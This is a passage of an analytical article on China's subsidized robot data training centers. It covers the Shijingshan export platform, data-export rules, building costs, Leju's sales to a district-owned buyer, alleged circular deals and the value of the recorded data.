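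Download counts are a poor measure of how much paid business a free dataset replaces. RoboMIND had passed 50 million downloads by late October, according to *四个"全球第一"* (2026), a press release from its developer. The dataset has more than 300,000 recordings, each in a separate file, so if every file counts as a download, 50 million downloads equal only about 160 complete copies. OpenLET's 3 million downloads by nearly 16,000 developers also average almost 190 per person.

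### The overseas sale promised for September

In July, Zhu said the center expected to sign its first overseas data deal at the China International Fair for Trade in Services in September. The cross-border platform opened there on 9 September. A district-owned company built it with China Telecom's Beijing branch.

*2026年服贸会｜AI重塑服务贸易的形态与边界* (Zhang and Yin, 2026) describes how a sale works. The seller lists a dataset, and a buyer orders it. The platform then checks whether the data may leave China. The parties sign a contract, the buyer pays, and the platform encrypts the data and sends it abroad. The buyer checks the delivery, and the platform files the records.

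Zhang and Yin report that the platform has "completed" this cycle. The phrase more likely describes what the platform can do than an actual sale, because The Beijing News's *2026服贸会开放合作主题论坛举行，六项合作集中落地* (2026) uses a word closer to "built". Neither report names a buyer, a dataset or a price.

The Beijing News and Beijing Youth Daily describe the same agreements presented at the forum where the platform opened. They concern robot performances, biomedicine, investment in an AI company, digital art and cooperation with two universities. None is a sale of robot data to a foreign customer. The center may have signed a contract privately or later, but by early December 2026 there was no public evidence of the deal that Zhu had promised.

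PaXini's branch in Dongjiang, a bonded zone in Tianjin, exported data earlier, in May 2026, according to CAICT. This is probably what local officials call China's first export of embodied AI data. The export proves that a legal route exists, but CAICT does not identify the buyer or the price, so the case is not evidence of large foreign demand.

### Which data may leave China

Companies in China generally have to pass a government security assessment, file a standard contract or obtain certification before exporting important data or larger amounts of personal information. "Important data" is a legal category for data that could harm national security, the economy or public safety if leaked. Authorities in free trade zones can publish a negative list of the data that still needs one of these procedures. Companies there can export unlisted data without them, though other laws still apply.

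Beijing published a new list in May 2026. It applies across the city and covers nine fields and 612 types of data in 67 business situations, according to Xinhua. AI training data is one of the fields, Yicai reported when a Beijing development zone adopted its own version of the list in October. A seller of robot data therefore has to compare each dataset with the list. The Shijingshan platform offers to do this and to work out which procedure applies.

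The data PaXini exported under Tianjin's list contained no personal information or important data. A robot recording from a mock kitchen should be fairly easy to prepare in the same way, because the props belong to the center and staff can remove any faces. Head-camera video from a real home or factory is harder to prepare because it may show family members, documents or a confidential production process. Training halls have trouble matching the variety of real places, but their data may be easier to export.

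Luo Yuhan, marketing chief of the Beijing data company Xingyi, told Tianjin Daily (2026), in *具身智能数据出海全链条服务中心落地东疆*, that companies sending data abroad have to deal with separate institutions for data exports, delivery, equipment and foreign payments. On 2 December, Dongjiang announced a service center that combines these steps and plans to help companies lease robots for use abroad. Xingyi will be one of its first test cases, in direct competition with the platform in Shijingshan.

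## Public money and the spread of training centers across China

Many places in China, including Shijingshan and Dongjiang, are trying to build a robot data business with public help. By the end of June 2026, CAICT had counted more than 70 training centers in operation and another 46 planned or under construction, though it calls the count incomplete. The centers are in 18 of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions, with the densest groups around Shanghai and Beijing and in the Pearl River Delta.

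CAICT's total is well above Rest of World's earlier count of state-funded centers, but the difference does not measure growth because CAICT also counts sites that companies built for themselves.

### Why so many centers look alike

Factory settings are the most common type, present in 86% of the centers, according to CAICT. Factory tasks suit today's robots because the surroundings are controlled and each job has clear limits. Nearly 40% of the factory settings involve storing or moving goods. Home and shop settings are the next most common, and about a quarter of the centers have settings for hazardous or emergency work.

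More than 60% of the centers cover at least three industries, and only about 18% concentrate on one. Of the general centers, 44% have the same combination of factory, home and shop. This is a sensible choice for a single city that wants to attract many kinds of customer, but when dozens of cities make it, they offer the same recordings to the same buyers.

Some centers follow local needs more closely. The one in Fangchenggang, a port city in Guangxi, has settings for metalworking, power distribution and border crossings. In Qingdao, the civil affairs bureau leads a center for elderly care and rehabilitation, and the bureau can offer real care homes as partners.

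Local governments also hope the centers will attract robot companies. CAICT credits the Qilin center in Shanghai with attracting more than 200 AI and robot companies to its neighborhood. This claim is as hard to check as the one about Shijingshan's 40 companies, because the center is in Zhangjiang, which was already one of China's best-known technology parks. Smaller cities have set up centers too, because they have lower rents and factories that the centers can copy.

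Companies run most of the training centers that CAICT lists outside China. LG converted a research site in Seoul, Apptronik opened a center in Texas, and Tutor Intelligence put 100 robots in a hall in Massachusetts. In Germany, the Technical University of Munich is building a center with the robot maker Neura. China has more centers, and local governments support more of them.

### National plans and local subsidies

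The outline of China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) calls for a coordinated layout of training centers for embodied AI. Orient Securities, the bank sponsoring Leju's planned stock market listing, quotes the passage in its listing recommendation letter, *上市保荐书* (2026). In a January 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing, eight ministries told officials to build training centers and pilot production sites for humanoid robots and to use the robots first in typical factories.

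A third policy moves training out of the halls and into real workplaces, through a campaign launched in 2026 by the industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned companies. According to CAICT, the campaign covers factories, services and hazardous work, and calls for places to train robots and test their abilities. The sample target of connecting a battery plug within 15 seconds comes from this campaign. Setting targets for finished tasks is an improvement on counting robots or data items.

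National plans set the direction, while local governments provide much of the land, buildings and cash. They issued more than 40 policy documents on the subject between 2024 and June 2026. Some provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects or subsidize purchases of humanoids, according to *Embodied AI* (2026), a report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Shijingshan's draft rules offered the same 30% to shared platforms. A national venture capital fund with three regional funds is worth 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, but it covers many new technologies, and MERICS does not say how much goes to training centers.

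There is no official total for what the centers have cost. The TMTPost column puts the investment at more than 10 billion yuan, without a breakdown. Two values from CAICT's range of building costs allow a rough check:

| Centers | At 50 million yuan each | At 100 million yuan each |
|---|---|---|
| 70 in operation | 3.5 billion yuan | 7 billion yuan |
| 116, including those planned or under construction | 5.8 billion yuan | 11.6 billion yuan |

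The column's total is therefore possible only if most centers are expensive and the total includes unfinished ones. Project costs vary widely. Hefei spent 58.95 million yuan on a center with 83 robots, or about 710,000 yuan per robot, more than twice the price of a typical humanoid. A project in Enyang, in Sichuan province, has a budget of 500 million yuan, including 210 million for the first phase. Private companies pay part of these sums, so even an accurate total would overstate public spending.

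### What Leju sold to Shijingshan

Some of the money goes to Leju, whose revenue rose from 55.5 million yuan in 2024 to 258.2 million in 2025, according to Orient Securities. Sales of its Kuavo robots, the model used at phase two, brought in 177.8 million. Data collection accounted for 79.9 million yuan of that, or 44.94%, according to the TMTPost column, which quotes Leju's prospectus.

Beijing Business Today's *机器人上市提速 乐聚仍待盈利拐点* (2026) gives the same percentage and reports that Leju won tenders to equip local data collection centers in several parts of China. As recently as 2024, research, education and business services supplied more than 90% of Kuavo revenue.

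Leju's largest customer in 2025 was Beijing Shijingshan Industrial Development Co, which the district owns. The TMTPost column reports that the company bought 33.4 million yuan of goods, 12.94% of Leju's revenue, and that an 82.95 million yuan contract between the two was still running. Both percentages match the totals from Orient Securities, so the column probably copied the figures correctly.

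There is weaker evidence that a Shijingshan investment fund owns shares in Leju, since the column cites trade media that in turn cite the prospectus. The district's state assets commission reportedly controls both the fund and the customer.

The payment fits what is known about phase two. Leju sold its Kuavos for an average of 308,100 yuan in 2025, so 33.4 million yuan would buy about 108, and the site has 100. If the money bought only those 100 robots, each cost about 8% more than the average, a small difference that extra equipment could explain.

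The full contract would cover about 269 robots at the average price, far more than phase two holds. It may include services, other equipment or later deliveries. Beijing Business Today reports that some of Leju's contracts with data centers have several parts, and that in 2025 the company booked revenue only for the parts it had completed. If all of the 33.4 million yuan came from this contract, Leju could still book another 40 to 50 million yuan, depending on whether the contract price includes value-added tax.

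The district helped to build the site, owns the company that bought the robots and reportedly controls a shareholder of the robot maker, Leju. In 2025 the district's science park administration also put a Leju project on running robots on a list for research support. These connections are a reason to ask whether the price was fair and how Leju won the order, but they are not evidence of wrongdoing. A company may sell to a customer with links to one of its shareholders, and disclosing the sale lets auditors and investors examine it. The Securities Association of China drew Leju by lot for an on-site inspection in 2026, which does not imply suspicion.

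Leju already depended on public customers before Shijingshan. Its largest customers in 2023 and 2024 were companies administered by a development zone in Mianyang, Sichuan. In 2025, Leju earned only 6.9 million yuan from robots for factories and almost 12 times as much from robots that collect data. Beijing Business Today reports the 6.9 million yuan as 3.88% of Leju's total revenue, but the percentage fits Kuavo revenue instead.

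### How one payment becomes both investment and revenue

Suppose a district-owned company buys 100 robots for 30 million yuan and expects to use them for three years. The robot maker can book the whole sale as revenue as soon as it has delivered the robots. For the center, the robots are an investment, and it spreads their cost over the years of use:

| Year | District pays for robots | Center's yearly robot cost | Maker's revenue |
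|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 million yuan | 10 million yuan | 30 million yuan |
| 2 | 0 | 10 million yuan | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 million yuan | 0 |

Both sets of accounts are correct, but investors who treat the 30 million yuan as demand that will return every year will overvalue the maker. The maker has to equip another center to earn the same amount in the second year, and more than one to grow. A public body that owns shares in the maker also gains on paper when revenue rises, which is one reason to disclose such links.

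The center has to earn at least 10 million yuan a year from data or services to cover the cost of the robots. If it can't, the district has in effect subsidized the robot maker. That may be a reasonable policy, but the sale would then be little evidence of demand for the data.

Training centers were major customers for humanoid makers while the industry was small. Seventy centers with 100 each would have 7,000 robots. China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, according to MERICS, which names training centers among the main users. The centers' real share of production is smaller than these figures imply, because some centers have fewer robots, many of the robots are not humanoids, and the centers opened over more than one year.

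The 46 planned centers would need another 4,600 robots on the same assumption. China Youth Daily reports that the industry ministry expects companies to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, so these centers could absorb less than 5% of them. The newspaper also reports that companies shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of the year, well above Zhu Kai's figure of 23,000. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of a humanoid. By either count, makers need many customers besides training centers.

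Some of those customers are public as well. Blue Whale News, a Chinese business outlet, counted 218 published contract awards for humanoid and other embodied AI robots in the first half of 2026, worth a total of 1.72 billion yuan. According to the TMTPost column, which summarizes the count, one of its three categories consists of local government projects to attract industry. These include robots for government service halls, tourist sites and data centers. The average award was about 7.9 million yuan, less than a tenth of the value of Leju's contract in Shijingshan.

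### Caijing's account of circular deals

Caijing's October 2026 investigation also described money moving in a loop in some data collection projects. According to the TMTPost column's summary, a local government or state-owned company provides the money, the hall and the settings. The new center buys robots, and the robot maker books the revenue. Orders for data then send money back around the loop. All the participants can report results, even though no final customer has paid with its own money.

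A loop of this kind can still involve real business. A robot maker might sell a center 5 million yuan worth of robots and buy 5 million yuan worth of recordings from it to train its own model. If both sides deliver what they sold and use what they bought, the deal is close to barter, and the revenue figures exaggerate outside demand.

The more serious allegation concerns deals in which nothing is delivered, like the one the data trader described. In more complicated versions, parts suppliers and subsidiaries also take part, and the money passes through three or four companies before it returns to the first. Each transfer can look like an ordinary sale, so to detect such a deal, an auditor would have to follow the money through all the companies and check that the robots and recordings had arrived.

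Caijing named no companies and its account remains unconfirmed, so it cannot be linked to any particular robot maker or training center. Caijing also did not estimate how common such deals are.

### Ten million hours on paper

CAICT estimates that the centers already open will produce on the order of ten million hours of data in 2026. This is close to the 12.7 million hours it estimates are needed for a "ChatGPT moment" and would seem to solve most of the shortage within about a year.

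The number is high for robots alone. At 100 robots per center and 875 usable hours per robot, 70 centers would produce about 6.1 million hours. The rest would have to come from extra shifts, larger centers or recordings of people. JD.com plans to gather 5 million hours of human video within a year, according to the TMTPost column.

CAICT itself warns that much of this data may also never be usable. Many centers set targets for volume without first asking which task the data should improve. Some then leave all training and testing to the customer, so they don't find out which recordings helped and can't correct the next batch.

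The choice of tasks also limits the value of the data. CAICT finds that centers often record tasks that are easy to record and look good to visitors, such as folding towels or tidying a table. Even for these tasks, they may use only a few kinds of table and arrangements of objects. Few record the harder work a robot would need to do in a laundry, such as taking a tangled heap of wet clothes out of a washing machine and hanging it up.

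Combining data from several centers could increase its variety, but a large number of centers can still produce many separate datasets. Their recordings are often incompatible because the centers use different sensors, labels and quality rules. Companies also have reasons not to share data, because their collection methods are part of their competitive advantage.

CAICT expects centers that only sell recordings to lose their appeal once many robots work in real factories and shops and send back their own data. It thinks some centers will fail to cover their costs and will have to specialize, for example in testing robots or supplying collection software.

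Contributors to CAICT's survey include AgiBot, the Beijing humanoid robot innovation center and the company that develops Shijingshan's science park. They had little reason to exaggerate the problems of training centers, so these criticisms carry some weight. But the contributors did have an interest in the survey's conclusion that the model will mature in the long run.

### Local industries, common rules and star ratings

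CAICT advises centers to build on expertise their region or owner already has. Yuhetian, a cleaning company, did this in Shenzhen, where its subsidiary and AgiBot built a center to train robots for tasks such as wiping washbasins and cleaning toilets. Yuhetian could use the robots itself, so the center does not depend only on selling data to outside buyers.

Within each field, CAICT wants centers to move from tasks with one object in a fixed place to tasks with many objects placed randomly among obstacles. AgiBot's own site has three levels of difficulty, more than 200 tasks and over 3,000 kinds of object. CAICT also wants centers to train a model with their data, test it on a robot in the same hall and use its failures to decide what to record next. That would cost more per recorded hour but could reduce the number of useless hours.

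CAICT suggests that centers first draw income from government subsidies, educational visits and robot performances, then sell standard datasets, and later offer training as a complete service. It thus acknowledges that data sales alone will not support most centers at first. It sets no deadline or sales target after which a local government should stop paying subsidies.

Common standards could help buyers compare centers. China now has its first industry standard for the quality of embodied AI datasets. A second standard, still in preparation, will give training centers up to five stars, covering their settings, equipment, data work, management and risk control. General centers will have to show that their data works across several industries and robot types, while specialized ones will have to show depth in one industry.

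The effect of the ratings will depend on what earns a star. If equipment and the number of settings count heavily, cities will have another reason to build large halls. If successful tests on a customer's robot count more, the ratings could direct public money to the centers that help robots work. A common data format would make recordings easier to pool, although companies would still be unwilling to share data they regard as trade secrets.

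### When public money can help

Suppose a dataset costs 10 million yuan to produce and would save each of 20 robot companies 1 million yuan. Together they would save 20 million yuan, twice the cost. But no company would save enough to justify paying for it alone, and each has a reason to wait for the others. If a local government pays and all 20 companies can use the data, it can create more value than it spends. This is the usual economic argument for publicly funding a shared input.

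The current market has some duplication, because many companies run their own collection sites and pay separately for similar work. A shared site would be most useful to small firms and universities that can't afford 100 robots.

The argument is weaker if the data stays private. When a subsidized center records a task for one company and no one else may use the data, the public has paid part of that company's research costs. Some centers do share data. The Qilin center in Shanghai released the first 6,000 minutes, about a tenth, of a dataset with more than 60,000 minutes, according to the TMTPost column. By July 2026, Leju's OpenLET community had released robot data equal to about 1% of phase two's estimated annual output. Centers could publish more recordings of ordinary kitchen and shop tasks even if factory recordings stay secret.

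Wuxi has tried rewarding factories that let the city's data group record their workers. The factories can receive a share of the income from the data, or credits for computing power and AI models. The group also helps them establish who owns the recordings. Unlike a subsidy for another mock workshop, this arrangement gives factories a reason to allow recording.

Another argument is that early public orders let robot makers produce more and learn to do it cheaply. The TMTPost column compares training centers with solar power and electric cars, two industries that grew with state support and whose products then became much cheaper. It also mentions China's leading computer vision companies, a less encouraging precedent because several of them kept losing money for years.

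Leju's prices are some evidence of falling costs. Sales of its Kuavo robot rose from about 32 in 2024 to 577 in 2025, while the average price fell by 26%, from 413,900 to 308,100 yuan. Beijing Business Today reports that the company cut prices deliberately to compete. The average was also lower because of revenue that Leju had not yet booked from its data center contracts.

The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell only from 44.3% to 40.8%. If that margin also applied to Kuavos, the cost of making one fell by about 21%, from 231,000 to 182,000 yuan. The estimate is rough because the margin includes Leju's small educational robots. It suggests that larger orders reduced costs, but Leju still lost 71 million yuan in 2025 and doesn't expect to make a profit before 2028.

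MERICS cites an estimate that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan, the price at which it would pay for itself in two years by replacing a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year. If Leju's price kept falling at its 2025 rate, it would reach that level in a little over two years. But the founder of UBTech, another Chinese robot maker, says humanoids in factories are half as efficient as people. A robot that does half a worker's job would have to cost 80,000 yuan to pay for itself as quickly. Cheaper production is therefore unlikely to create the market unless the robots also get better at their work.

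### The risks of building too many

Public orders can also support too many companies and too many training centers. China has around 150 makers of humanoid robots, and MERICS describes a price war among companies that are already losing money. A subsidized order may help a promising maker survive until its robots are useful, but it can also prop up a maker whose robots will never be useful. Local governments are unlikely to distinguish between the two if they mainly want a robot company in their own district.

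They can also misjudge the market. When phase one opened, Shijingshan expected a market for robot data services worth 5 billion yuan within three years, according to the TMTPost column. At 1,000 yuan an hour, that would be 5 million hours of data, at least five times CAICT's estimate of the world's current stock of high-quality recordings. RealMan's robots were gone within 18 months of the opening.

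The form of the subsidy affects who bears this risk. A district that buys robots pays the same whether they work two shifts or stand idle. If it spent 33.4 million yuan on data instead, it could buy about 111,000 hours at 300 yuan an hour and reject recordings that failed inspection. The center would then have to finance the robots itself, which many young companies can't do. A government could split the risk by paying for part of the equipment upfront and the rest when customers use the data or a robot reaches an agreed success rate.

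China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, proposes to use training centers and pilot sites to relieve the shortage of robot data, but has warned against places following the trend blindly and all at once. In October 2026, it told China Youth Daily that it would coordinate where centers go and strengthen the supply of data, models and standards. More than 70 centers are already open, and this coordination will matter most for the 46 still in preparation, because changing or canceling a plan is much cheaper than finding customers for a finished hall.
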